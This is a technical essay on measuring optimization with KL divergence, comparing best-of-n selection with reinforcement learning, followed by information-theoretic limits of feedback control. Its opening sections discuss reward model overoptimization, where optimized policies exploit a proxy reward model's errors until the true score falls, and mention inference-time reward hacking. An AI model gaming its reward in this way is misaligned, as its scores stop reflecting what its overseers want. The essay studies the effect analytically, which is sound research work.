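The formula was popular partly because it let researchers plot best-of-n on the same axis as reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The best-known such comparison is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Its policies were GPT-3-era models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, so the result is now historical.

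"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" studies what happens when a policy is optimized against an imperfect *reward model*, a model that scores responses by predicting which ones people would prefer. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score. The score rose at first, then fell as the policies began to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

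"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fits the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The fitted curve is d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still predicted the scores well when tested up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

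In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the base policy than best-of-n to get the same gain. It also reached a larger KL divergence before the gold score began to fall. Best-of-n stays close to the base policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues calculated best-of-n's KL divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, so any correction for repeated responses would lower that figure and widen the difference.

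Most of the training runs had no penalty for moving away from the base policy, but this may not explain the extra KL. Adding a penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL, although the paper warns that this result might depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different methods. A policy can change in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, and a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. When they measured optimization by the proxy score instead, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

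### Separating the KL that the reward can see

It is possible to deal with the first part of their objection by splitting the KL divergence in two. Let s be the score of a response x. Since the score is determined by the response, p(x) = p(s) p(x|s), and the same holds for q. Taking the log of the ratio and averaging over p gives the *chain rule*:

D(p‖q) = D(p(s)‖q(s)) + E_p[D(p(x|s)‖q(x|s))].

The first term measures how far the distribution of scores has moved. The second measures how much the relative probabilities of responses with the same score have changed, which doesn't affect the reward.

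For best-of-n the second term is zero. The selector uses only scores, so once the winning score is known, the winning response is a random base-policy response with that score. This holds even when candidates tie, provided the selector breaks ties at random. Because the second term is zero, a formula derived from ranks gives the KL divergence between whole responses. Mroueh explicitly assumes the same condition, requiring that a single random rule turn scores back into responses for both the base policy and best-of-n.

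A trained policy has no such guarantee. Suppose training produces exactly the same distribution of scores as best-of-16, but also makes every response open with a phrase that, at every score, opened one in eight base responses. The phrase adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the second term. The policy's total is 5.65 bits, compared with 2.65 for best-of-16, and its reward is no higher.

Small drifts can have the same effect. The KL divergence of a text is the sum of the average divergences at each token (a word or part of a word). A divergence of 0.01 bits per token is hard to notice, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 5 bits.

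Reward models give scores to so many decimal places that almost every response has its own score. If the split uses these raw scores, the score identifies the response, and the second term is zero for any policy. Grouping scores into bands fixes this. With a hundred bands, each covering 1 per cent of the baseline, only about 0.0015 of best-of-16's 2.65 bits are inside the bands, whereas the trained policy's opening phrase would still contribute its 3 bits there.

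*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version with two bands, correct and incorrect answers. It splits the KL divergence into terms for how often the model is correct, how it chooses among correct answers and how it chooses among incorrect ones. The paper measures divergence in the opposite direction, from the base policy to the trained one, but the algebra is the same. It argues that the usual KL penalty holds training back because it discourages any change in how often the model is correct, even an improvement. It therefore penalizes only changes in how the model chooses among correct answers, to preserve the variety of solutions the model already had.

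When the only two reward bands are correct and incorrect, the reward-relevant part can be small. Raising a model's accuracy from 25 to 90 per cent takes 1.37 bits in the direction used here, and perfect accuracy would take 2. If the whole policy moves by 20 bits in reaching 90 per cent, more than 18 of those bits come from changes in which correct answers and which incorrect answers it gives.

The second part of Gao and colleagues' objection still applies to reward-relevant KL. If a model refuses each request half the time before training and never refuses afterward, the KL may be only 1 bit. Users would notice this change far more than many 5-bit changes in style. Reward-relevant KL measures how unusual the new scores would be under the base policy, not how large the practical difference is.

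### How efficiently best-of-n uses KL

The policy with the highest average reward for a given KL divergence from the base policy is a *tilted* version of the base policy. It multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ sets how strong the tilt is, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce this policy if training worked perfectly. The tilt depends on a response only through its reward, so, as with best-of-n, all of the KL divergence comes from the change in the distribution of rewards.

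Best-of-n comes very close to this optimum when the reward is the *win rate*, the chance of beating a fresh draw from the base policy. Without ties, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues also consider a filter that keeps drawing responses until one reaches a fixed threshold. The table compares the optimum, best-of-n and the filter at the same KL divergence.

| Policy, at 2.65 bits of KL | Win rate | Average number of draws |
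|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum | 94.13% | not a sampling method |
| Best-of-16 | 94.12% | 16 |
| Filter accepting the top 16% | 92.0% | 6.3 |

No trained policy with a KL divergence of 2.65 bits, the same as best-of-16's, can beat best-of-16's win rate by more than about a hundredth of a percentage point. The filter has a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence, but a higher one for the same average number of draws. If it accepts only the top sixteenth of samples, it also needs 16 draws on average, and its win rate is 96.9 per cent with a KL divergence of 4 bits.

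The gap to the optimum is larger if the reward is the raw score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Mroueh shows that a policy with a KL of D nats from the base policy can gain at most √(2D) standard deviations, and that the tilted policy reaches this limit. The tilted policy therefore achieves the same gain with 2.25 bits of KL, and best-of-16 uses about 18 per cent more than that.

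The difference can be larger still when there are only a few possible outcomes. An example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) has three outcomes, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 raises the average reward to 0.419 with a KL divergence of 1.78 bits, while a tilted policy reaches the same reward with 1.10 bits. Best-of-n approaches the optimum here only when n is around 50.

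The paper's remedy, soft best-of-n, also draws n candidates but picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/λ). A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives the base policy. For any fixed λ, the KL divergence between the tilted optimum and soft best-of-n shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another variant, Best-of-Poisson, in which the number of candidates is random. It nearly matches the tilted optimum and has only one setting to adjust.

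Selecting at several points in a text changes how much KL divergence a given number of draws can produce. Suppose a text consists of four independent parts, and a selector picks the best of 16 versions of each. KL divergences over independent parts add, so the total is 10.6 bits, for the same amount of generated text as 16 complete drafts. Reaching that total by choosing among complete drafts would take about 4,200 drafts. Beirami and colleagues similarly report that selecting block by block in language models generally gives comparable trade-offs between reward and KL with an n about ten times smaller.

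### Trained policies since 2025

Later work mostly agrees with Gao and colleagues about how much KL divergence training uses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still describes the KL divergence of online methods such as PPO, the algorithm Gao and colleagues used, as much higher than that of best-of-n. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) summarize earlier experiments as showing that best-of-n matches or beats trained policies on reward for a given KL, provided selection uses the true reward. With a poor proxy, a large n makes best-of-n exploit the proxy's errors, and they find that soft best-of-n helps.

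Trained methods also differ from one another. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) varies the strength of the KL penalty for several of them on three datasets, and finds that its own method, DAR, gets more reward with less KL. However, DAR's penalty is measured against a blend of the original policy and the current one, and the paper reports DAR's KL against that same blend. Some of DAR's advantage may therefore come from the different baseline.

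Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the most recent large study in the style of Gao and colleagues, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and used them both for best-of-n and for a tilted policy that reweights them. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 labelled comparisons. Under both methods, the highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

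That result suggests that best-of-n and reinforcement learning behave alike when reinforcement learning reaches its ideal target, and that much of the extra KL Gao and colleagues saw comes from the training process. The evidence is indirect because Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing responses and left policy training to future work. A direct test would train a policy, group its responses into reward bands, and measure how much of its KL divergence falls within those bands.

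## Measuring one step of feedback control against open-loop control

Choosing the best of n candidates gives a KL divergence of at most log n, so an engineer choosing among 16 designs gets less than 4 bits however good her test is. A single step of feedback control has a similar limit, which depends on how much information the controller's actions carry about the system's state. If they carry 3 bits, the controller can remove at most 3 bits more entropy than the maximum for open-loop control, which acts without observing the state.

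*Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems* (Touchette, 2000) introduces the idea with a railway signalman who sets a junction where two tracks merge into one. To prevent a crash, he has to know which track the next train is on, which takes 1 bit per train if both tracks are equally busy. With eight equally busy tracks, he needs 3 bits. He needs none if trains only ever use one track, or if the junction accepts trains from either track without being set. The information he needs therefore depends on how uncertain the situation is and on what the equipment can do by itself.

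### The model

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), describe one step of control with three random variables. X is the state of the system beforehand, C is the state of the controller, which determines its action, and X′ is the state of the system afterwards. The system starts in state x with probability p(x). The controller takes action c with probability p(c|x), which covers both its sensor and its decision rule. The system then moves to x′ with probability p(x′|x,c), which describes what the actuators do. The joint distribution is the product:

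p(x, c, x′) = p(x) p(c|x) p(x′|x,c).

Control is open-loop if C is independent of X, so that I(X;C) = 0, and closed-loop if I(X;C) > 0. Touchette's example of an open-loop device is a toaster, which pops up on schedule whether or not it contains bread.

This definition requires correlation but no sensor. Touchette counts a controller as closed-loop if it infers the present state from an earlier one without taking a new measurement. By the same test, a street lamp on a timer is closed-loop with respect to darkness, because it is mostly on when it is dark.

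I(X;C) also includes only the information about X that the action C carries. It can't exceed the entropy of C, so it is at most 1 bit for a controller with two possible actions, even if the controller uses a high-resolution photograph to choose between them.

The entropy reduction in this model, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), compares the system's entropy before and after control. This can differ from the reduction relative to a system left alone. Suppose a marble starts at one of eight equally likely places in a bowl and rolls to the bottom. Then ΔH is 3 bits even if the controller does nothing, although the reduction relative to the passive dynamics is zero. The model accounts for this by treating separately the entropy that an open-loop controller could remove.

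### What blind actions can do

A one-to-one action sends different states to different states, as when the dice player turns a die upside down, and leaves the entropy unchanged. A many-to-one action merges states, as a reset button does, and can lower the entropy without any observation. A one-to-many action adds randomness and can raise the entropy. In a chaotic system, every available action may raise the entropy, in which case the controller needs information just to keep it constant.

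Choosing at random among blind actions never does better than the best single action. Suppose a bit is 0 nine times in ten, and the only actions are to leave it or flip it. Either action, used every time, keeps the entropy at 0.469 bits. A controller that chooses between them by tossing a coin makes 0 and 1 equally likely, which raises the entropy to 1 bit.

### The theorem and its proof

Let ΔH_open^max, or M for short, be the largest entropy reduction that any single blind action can achieve from any starting distribution. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is

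ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X;C).

The proof treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of blind ones:

1. Suppose the controller has taken action c. Someone who knows only this gives the initial state the distribution p(x|c), which has entropy H(X|c). From there the system moves exactly as it would if it had started with the distribution p(x|c) and a blind controller had applied c. No blind action removes more than M bits from any start, so H(X|c) − H(X′|c) ≤ M.
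2. This holds for every action, so it also holds on average: H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ M.
3. Someone who doesn't know the action is on average at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does. So H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C), and by step 2, H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − M.
4. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + M. The difference H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information I(X;C), which completes the proof.

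Keeping track of what the inequalities discard gives an exact formula:

ΔH_closed = I(X;C) + [H(X|C) − H(X′|C)] − I(X′;C).

The first term is the information on which the action is based. The bracketed term is the entropy the actions remove by themselves, averaged over the situations in which the controller uses them. The last term is the information the final state still carries about the action. A controller falls short of the bound if its actions remove less than M on average, or if the final state still depends on which action it took.

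The dice player reaches the bound, and nobody limited to his two actions, turning the die over or leaving it alone, could remove more entropy. Both actions are one-to-one, so M is zero, and the 1 bit of entropy he removes equals the 1 bit of information his choice carries about the first face.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, a 2000 letter by Touchette and Lloyd, gives an earlier, more physical proof that builds on results Lloyd published in 1989. They embed the system and the controller in a larger closed system whose total entropy cannot change. If the controller starts out uncorrelated with the system, any entropy that leaves the system must go into the controller or the surroundings. Correlation between the controller and the system relaxes this requirement by up to I(X;C) bits. Touchette and Lloyd compare a feedback controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that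 cools a gas by observing its molecules.

### Why the starting distribution matters

M is a maximum over every possible starting distribution, not only the one the system actually has. A system with four equally likely states, and so 2 bits of entropy, shows the difference. The controller has two actions:

| Initial state | After action a | After action b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
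| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

If a blind controller always takes action a, the system ends in state 1 half the time and in states 3 and 4 a quarter of the time each. That distribution has 1.5 bits of entropy, so action a removes 0.5 bits. Action b and any random mixture of the two produce the same final distribution, so blind control from this starting distribution can remove at most 0.5 bits.

Now suppose the controller observes one bit: whether the state is in the pair {1, 2} or the pair {3, 4}. It takes action a for the first pair and b for the second. The system always ends in state 1, so the controller removes all 2 bits of entropy, 1.5 bits more than the best blind control.

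The theorem still holds because M is 1 bit rather than 0.5. Action a removes 1 bit when states 1 and 2 are equally likely at the start and the others never occur. No start does better, because each action merges only one pair of states. The bound is therefore 1 + 1 = 2 bits, exactly what the closed-loop controller removes. In the exact formula, the 1.5-bit gain has two parts. The observation contributes 1 bit directly, and the other 0.5 bits come from better merging. Merging removes 1 bit for the closed-loop controller, because the observation ensures that it always merges the pair the system is in, but only 0.5 bits for a blind controller, which picks the right pair half the time.

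The gain from one observed bit can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose a system has 1,024 equally likely states. Action a sends the first half to state 1 and leaves the second half alone, while action b sends the second half to state 1 and moves the first half into the vacated states. Blind control removes 4.5 bits of entropy. A controller that knows which half the state is in removes all 10, a gain of 5.5 bits. M is 9 bits here, so the bound is again exact.

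Touchette's thesis works through a similar case, a particle in a box with N positions and a sensor that reports only which half the particle is in. If the open-loop term is calculated too narrowly, the controller appears to break the theorem. Using the proper definition removes the apparent violation.

Summaries of the theorem can easily mislead on this point. The letter of 2000 defines the open-loop term only as the maximum decrease "that can be obtained by open-loop control", and *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) uses similar wording. If that means the largest decrease blind control can achieve from the actual initial distribution, the four-state system violates the inequality. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) omits the term and gives the mutual information as the limit on the whole reduction, which is correct only if no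 blind action can lower entropy. In the four-state system that limit would be 1 bit, but the controller removes 2. *Do-Divergence* avoids the maximization by using KL divergence to compare the controller with one that takes the same actions blindly.

The broad definition makes the theorem true but sometimes uninformative. Suppose the dice player can also set the die down with the 1 on top. That move removes all 2.585 bits of entropy without his looking at the die, so M rises from zero to 2.585 bits, and the theorem no longer implies that he needs any information. But the move is no use to a player who wants high faces. An observer who knows he never makes it can leave it out when calculating M, because the proof involves only actions that the controller actually takes.

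Touchette points out that for a particular system the maximum can also be taken over fewer starting distributions, just the actual one and the distributions p(x|c) that remain once the action is known. This doesn't change the answer for the four states, because one of those distributions is the even split between states 1 and 2.

### Efficiency, and a sensor that makes mistakes

Touchette defines the efficiency of a closed-loop controller as the extra entropy it removes per bit of information:

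η = (ΔH_closed − ΔH_open^max) / I(X;C).

By the theorem, the efficiency η is at most 1, and he calls a controller optimal if η equals 1. The four-state controller has an efficiency of (2 − 1)/1 = 1, so it is optimal. The 2004 paper writes the numerator as the final entropy under open-loop control minus the final entropy under closed-loop control. If we take the open-loop entropy from the actual start, the same controller has an efficiency of (1.5 − 0)/1 = 1.5. This exceeds the theorem's limit of 1, whereas the thesis version matches the theorem.

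Touchette and Lloyd apply the measure to a controller with a noisy sensor. The system is a single bit, and the controller tries to set it to 0 by flipping it whenever the sensor reads 1. The sensor is wrong with probability e. The final bit is 1 exactly when the sensor was wrong, so its entropy is H(e), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The actions are one-to-one, so M is zero, and

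ΔH_closed = H(X) − H(e), while I(X;C) = H(C) − H(e).

If the bit starts out 50/50, the sensor's readings are also 50/50, so H(C) = H(X) and the controller is optimal however noisy the sensor is. With a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, the controller gathers 0.531 bits of information and removes 0.531 bits of entropy. A sensor that is always wrong is as good as one that is always right, because the bit then always ends up as 1 and efficiency depends only on how predictable the result is, not on whether it is the intended one.

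The result is different if the bit starts as 1 only one time in ten and the sensor is still wrong one time in ten. The sensor then reads 1 in 18 per cent of cases, and half of those readings are wrong. The information is 0.211 bits, but the entropy reduction is zero, because the final bit is 1 as often as the initial bit was. No other decision rule would reduce the entropy. After a reading of 1, the state is 50/50 whether or not the controller flips it, and after a reading of 0, flipping only exchanges the probabilities of 0 and 1. All 0.211 bits end up in the last term of the exact formula, because someone who knows the reading can still predict the final bit better than someone who doesn't.

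With a worse sensor that is wrong one time in five, the controller still has 0.105 bits of information, but it raises the entropy by 0.253 bits compared with leaving the bit alone.

### A guessing game with unused information

The same thing happens on a larger scale in a game with binary strings. A computer picks one of the 32 five-digit strings at random, and a player enters a guess. The output is 00000 if the guess is right, and the string the computer picked if it is wrong. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

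A blind player can reduce the entropy very little. If she always guesses 11111, the output is 00000 two times in 32 and never 11111, so the entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. If she sees the first k digits before guessing, she copies those and fills in the rest with ones, so her guess carries k bits of information about the string.

For k below 5, her guess is right for 2ᵏ of the 32 strings. Including 00000, m = 2ᵏ + 1 strings lead to an output of 00000, and the entropy reduction is (m/32) log₂ m. If she sees all five digits, she is always right and removes all 5 bits. M is 1 bit because a fixed guess merges only two strings, which removes at most 1 bit. It removes the full bit if those two strings are equally likely and no others occur.

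| Digits seen (= bits of information) | Entropy removed (bits) | Gain over best blind guess, per bit seen | Efficiency η | Least information the theorem implies (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | −0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.15 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

The first digit adds less than a tenth of a bit to the reduction, and the fifth adds 2.83 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total reduction, not the reduction from each additional bit.

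The table also shows a drawback of the efficiency η, which is negative when the player sees one, two or three digits, even though seeing them helps her. This happens because the formula compares her with a blind player who has a much easier start. The gain over the best blind guess from the same start is never negative here, but it can exceed 1, as the four-state system showed. Anyone reporting an efficiency therefore needs to say which comparison it uses.

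A player with four digits has 4 bits of information, but the entropy reduction of 2.17 bits lets an observer infer only that she has at least 1.17. Most of the difference is the 1.89 bits of mutual information that remain between her guess and the output, because the output begins with the same four digits as her guess when the guess is wrong.

The test works better if the computer picks only strings that end in 1. There are 16 such strings, so the initial entropy is 4 bits, and the player who sees four digits now always guesses correctly and removes all 4. With M at 1 bit, the theorem implies that she has at least 3 bits of information. Touchette's narrower maximum gives a tighter bound. It covers only the 16 equally likely strings and the single strings left once her guess is known. No fixed guess lowers the entropy of any of these, so M is zero and the theorem gives the true figure of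 4 bits.

Even complete information does not guarantee a reduction in entropy. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each has 5 bits of information about the string. But every digit she enters is wrong, so the output is always the original string and she removes no entropy.

### Correcting a continuous error

Most engineering control involves quantities such as position or temperature. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a *proportional controller*, which measures how far the system is from its target and moves it back by that amount. If X is the error and C is the measured error, the new error is X′ = X − C. Each action shifts all possible errors by the same amount, which doesn't change the entropy of the error, so M is zero.

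In their first version, the sensor is coarse but otherwise accurate. Suppose a machine's error is evenly spread over 8 millimetres and the sensor reports which 2-millimetre cell it falls in. There are four cells, so the reading carries 2 bits. The controller shifts the centre of that cell to the target, which leaves an error evenly spread over 2 millimetres. This removes 2 bits of entropy using 2 bits of information, an efficiency of 1. If the engineer who cut her process's error to a quarter used shifts like these, she needed at least 2 bits of information for each correction.

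Their second version has a sensor with random noise. The error X is normally distributed with mean zero and variance P, and the reading is C = X + Z, where the noise Z is normal with variance N. Subtracting the whole reading leaves X − (X + Z) = −Z. The controller has replaced the original error with the sensor's noise. A normal distribution with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ log(2πeσ²), so

ΔH_closed = ½ log(P/N), while I(X;C) = ½ log(1 + P/N).

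The entropy reduction is always smaller than the information, though the gap becomes negligible when the noise is small. The controller loses efficiency because it corrects by the full reading. A large reading is usually partly noise, so the correction overshoots, and the final error remains correlated with the reading.

The remedy is to subtract only a fraction γ of the reading, where γ = P/(P + N). The new error is (1 − γ)X − γZ, and its variance is

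(1 − γ)²P + γ²N = PN/(P + N).

The original variance P is 1 + P/N times the final variance, so the entropy reduction is now ½ log(1 + P/N). This equals the information, so the efficiency is 1 for any amount of noise. With this gain the final error is uncorrelated with the reading. Since the variables are normal, the two are also independent, and I(X′;C) is zero. The same γ that uses all the information also minimizes the final variance.

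| Error variance ÷ noise variance | Information (bits) | Removed by full correction (bits) | Removed with gain γ (bits) | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.21 | −0.79 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

When the sensor noise is as large as the error itself, full correction replaces the error with another of the same size. If the noise is larger, full correction increases the error, but partial correction can still reduce it because the sensor reading carries a little information.

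These figures are for one correction. A controller that runs continuously has to keep gathering information as new disturbances arrive. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) bounds the rate at which it must do so.

### Turning error variance into bits

Engineers usually report how much a controller reduces the variance of the error. For normally distributed errors, the formula for entropy converts this directly:

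entropy reduction = ½ log₂(variance before / variance after).

Cutting the variance to a quarter halves the standard deviation and removes 1 bit. The engineer who cut her error to a quarter gets 2 bits whether she reports the error or its variance, because the logarithm of the variance ratio is multiplied by ½.

The conversion is exact if the errors are normally distributed both before and after control. It is also exact for any other distribution if control shrinks it without changing its shape, as in the coarse-sensor example. If the shape changes, the conversion can be badly wrong.

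Suppose 99 per cent of a machine's errors have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, but in 1 per cent of cases a fault raises this to 100 millimetres. The overall variance is about 101, nearly all of it due to the faults. A controller that prevents the faults reduces the variance to 1, which the formula converts to 3.3 bits. The true entropy reduction is less than 0.15 bits, because faults were rare and the typical error is as unpredictable as before.

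The formula can also give too small a figure. Suppose the errors before control were normal with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and after control the machine always stops exactly 1 millimetre to the left or right of the target, equally often. The variance hasn't changed, so the formula gives zero. But if errors are measured to the nearest tenth of a millimetre, the entropy has fallen from about 5.4 bits to 1 bit.

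A normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so the formula never overestimates the reduction if the errors were normal before control, and never underestimates it if they are normal afterwards.

Mean squared error needs more care than variance because it includes any constant offset from the target. Suppose a machine's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, but centred 3 millimetres to the left of the target. Its mean squared error is 1 + 9 = 10 square millimetres. Recalibrating the machine reduces this to 1, which gives 1.66 bits in the formula. But the entropy hasn't changed, because recalibration is a fixed shift that needs no information about any individual error. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 6.5 bits, all of it due to the shift.

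## Measuring control that runs indefinitely

Recalibrating a machine is a single job, but many controllers have to keep working. An autopilot corrects an aircraft's course for the whole flight, and the errors start growing again as soon as it switches off. For such controllers, the total entropy reduction in bits can depend mostly on how long the observer waits before measuring.

Suppose a quantity x should stay at zero, but at every step it doubles and picks up random noise with a variance of 1, so that x → 2x + noise. A controller measures x exactly and subtracts 2x, which leaves only the latest noise. The variance then stays at 1 for as long as the controller runs. Without a controller, a system that starts at zero has a variance of 1, then 5, 21, 85 and so on. Its standard deviation roughly doubles at each step, which adds about 1 bit of entropy.

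After 10 steps the uncontrolled variance is 349,525, so the controller's entropy reduction is ½ log₂ 349,525 = 9.2 bits. After 20 steps it is 19.2 bits, although the controller behaves exactly as it did at step 10. KL divergence has the same problem, rising from 8.5 bits to 18.5.

The score stays the same over time if the baseline is the controlled system with its control switched off for one step. Whenever that step occurs, the variance rises from 1 to 4 + 1 = 5, so the score is ½ log₂ 5 ≈ 1.16 bits. The table compares the two baselines for this system and two milder ones, each with a controller that holds the variance at 1.

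| Uncontrolled system | Never controlled, after 10 steps (bits) | Never controlled, after 20 steps (bits) | Released for one step (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → 2x + noise | 9.21 | 19.21 | 1.16 |
| x → x + noise | 1.66 | 2.16 | 0.50 |
| x → x/2 + noise | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Only the last system settles down by itself, so only there does the never-controlled baseline give a fixed score.

The 1.16 bits are a rate, because the controller has to remove that much entropy again at every step. Over 10 steps it removes 11.6 bits, more than the 9.2 bits measured at the end. The total is larger because the controller keeps the distribution narrow, and noise adds more entropy to a narrow distribution than to a wide one.

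### The data-rate theorem

In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, the control theorists Nair, Evans and colleagues asked for the lowest rate, in bits per unit time, at which a controller can receive information and still stabilise a given system. For linear systems, the *data-rate theorem* gives the answer. If each step multiplies x by a factor a larger than 1, the controller needs at least log₂ a bits per step. A system with several dimensions needs the sum of these logarithms over only the directions in which it expands.

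For the doubling system, the threshold is 1 bit per step. An interval known to contain x doubles in width after one step, and 1 bit is enough to identify which half contains x. With less than 1 bit per step, the interval grows without limit.

The theorem says whether the error can stay bounded, but not how small it can be. Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, give a lower bound on the information needed for a particular error, and the bound is exact for a single variable with normally distributed noise. Holding the doubling system at variance b takes

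1 + ½ log₂(1 + 1/(b − 1)) bits per step.

The information here is *directed information*, which counts only what each new action reveals about the state beyond what earlier actions had already revealed.

| Variance held | Entropy gained if released for one step (bits) | Least information per step (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| 1.1 | 1.15 | 2.73 |
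| 1.01 | 1.16 | 4.33 |
| 1 | 1.16 | infinite |

The controller in the opening example is in the bottom row. To subtract exactly 2x, it needs the value of x to infinitely many decimal places, yet it removes only 1.16 bits of entropy per step. A controller that allows a variance of 1.1 removes almost as much entropy using 2.73 bits of information per step. The information a controller needs per step can therefore be far larger than the entropy it removes, which measures only the result of control.

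The theorem's classical form also assumes that a sensor measures the state perfectly and that information is lost only on the way to the controller. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, drop that assumption. They prove that the sensor's readings must carry information about the expanding directions at or above the threshold rate, even if the sensor is noisy or nonlinear. Exceeding the threshold may not be enough, because rare large errors can keep the variance high even when entropy is low. Their sufficient condition therefore adds a term for how far the remaining uncertainty is from a normal distribution.

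Nonlinear systems are harder than linear ones. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out that holding a nonlinear system at a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it globally are fundamentally different problems, while similar methods handle all three for linear systems.

Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, bound the communication rate a nonlinear system needs over n steps. If F is the least directed information per step that achieves a given performance, the required rate is at least F and at most F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 + 1/n. The gap between these bounds is more than 4 bits when F is 1 bit, which is too loose to be very informative, but only about 9 per cent of F when F is 100 bits.

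### Releasing the system for an instant

A more general result uses the same baseline as the 1.16-bit score, but releases the system for an instant instead of a whole step. In *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, Leighton and colleagues at Yale consider a controller that holds a noisy system in a steady state. If the controller switched off, the passive dynamics would start to raise the system's entropy. The speed of that rise at the moment of switching off is the *passive entropy rate*, and they prove that

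information rate from state to control action ≥ passive entropy rate.

Both are in nats per unit time. The information rate again counts only what each new action adds. Touchette and Lloyd had already explained that in continuous time, the plain mutual information between state and action includes correlations built up in the past, so it doesn't shrink with the time step, and dividing it by ever shorter steps gives infinity. They proposed conditioning on the controller's earlier actions.

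The proof by Leighton and colleagues divides a short interval into two steps. First the controller shifts the state, and then the passive dynamics act. In a steady state, the distribution is the same at the end of the interval as at the start, so the controller must remove exactly the entropy that the passive dynamics add.

A shift of known size doesn't change entropy. The controller can lower entropy only by making its shift depend on the state, which it does using the new information. Its earlier actions also carry information about the state, but in a steady state the amount stays the same from one interval to the next, and the passive dynamics can't increase it. The new information must therefore be at least as large as the whole reduction, much as in the one-step theorem when blind actions can't reduce entropy.

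The simplest example is a bit that flips at random at rate γ while a controller tries to keep it at 0. Suppose γ is 1 and the bit is at 0 with probability 0.7. When the controller stops acting, the probability of 0 initially falls at a rate of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At that moment, entropy rises by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 nats per unit of probability that moves from 0 to 1. The passive entropy rate is therefore 0.4 × 0.847 = 0.34 nats, or 0.49 bits, per unit time.

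The total entropy reduction in this task can't exceed 1 bit, because the bit would be 0 half the time if left alone. Relative to that baseline, holding the bit at 0 with probability 0.7 reduces its entropy by 0.12 bits. The reduction is 0.92 bits at probability 0.99 and 0.99 bits at probability 0.999. That last improvement adds only 0.07 bits to the total, but it raises the minimum information rate from 6.5 to 9.9 bits per unit time, because the controller has to catch each error much sooner.

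### Running the passive dynamics backwards

Leighton and colleagues also construct a controller that reaches the bound whenever the passive dynamics are the same in every state. The controller in effect runs the passive dynamics backwards. Given the present state, it calculates the probability that the passive dynamics brought the system there from each possible earlier state, draws one of those earlier states at random according to these probabilities, and moves the system to it.

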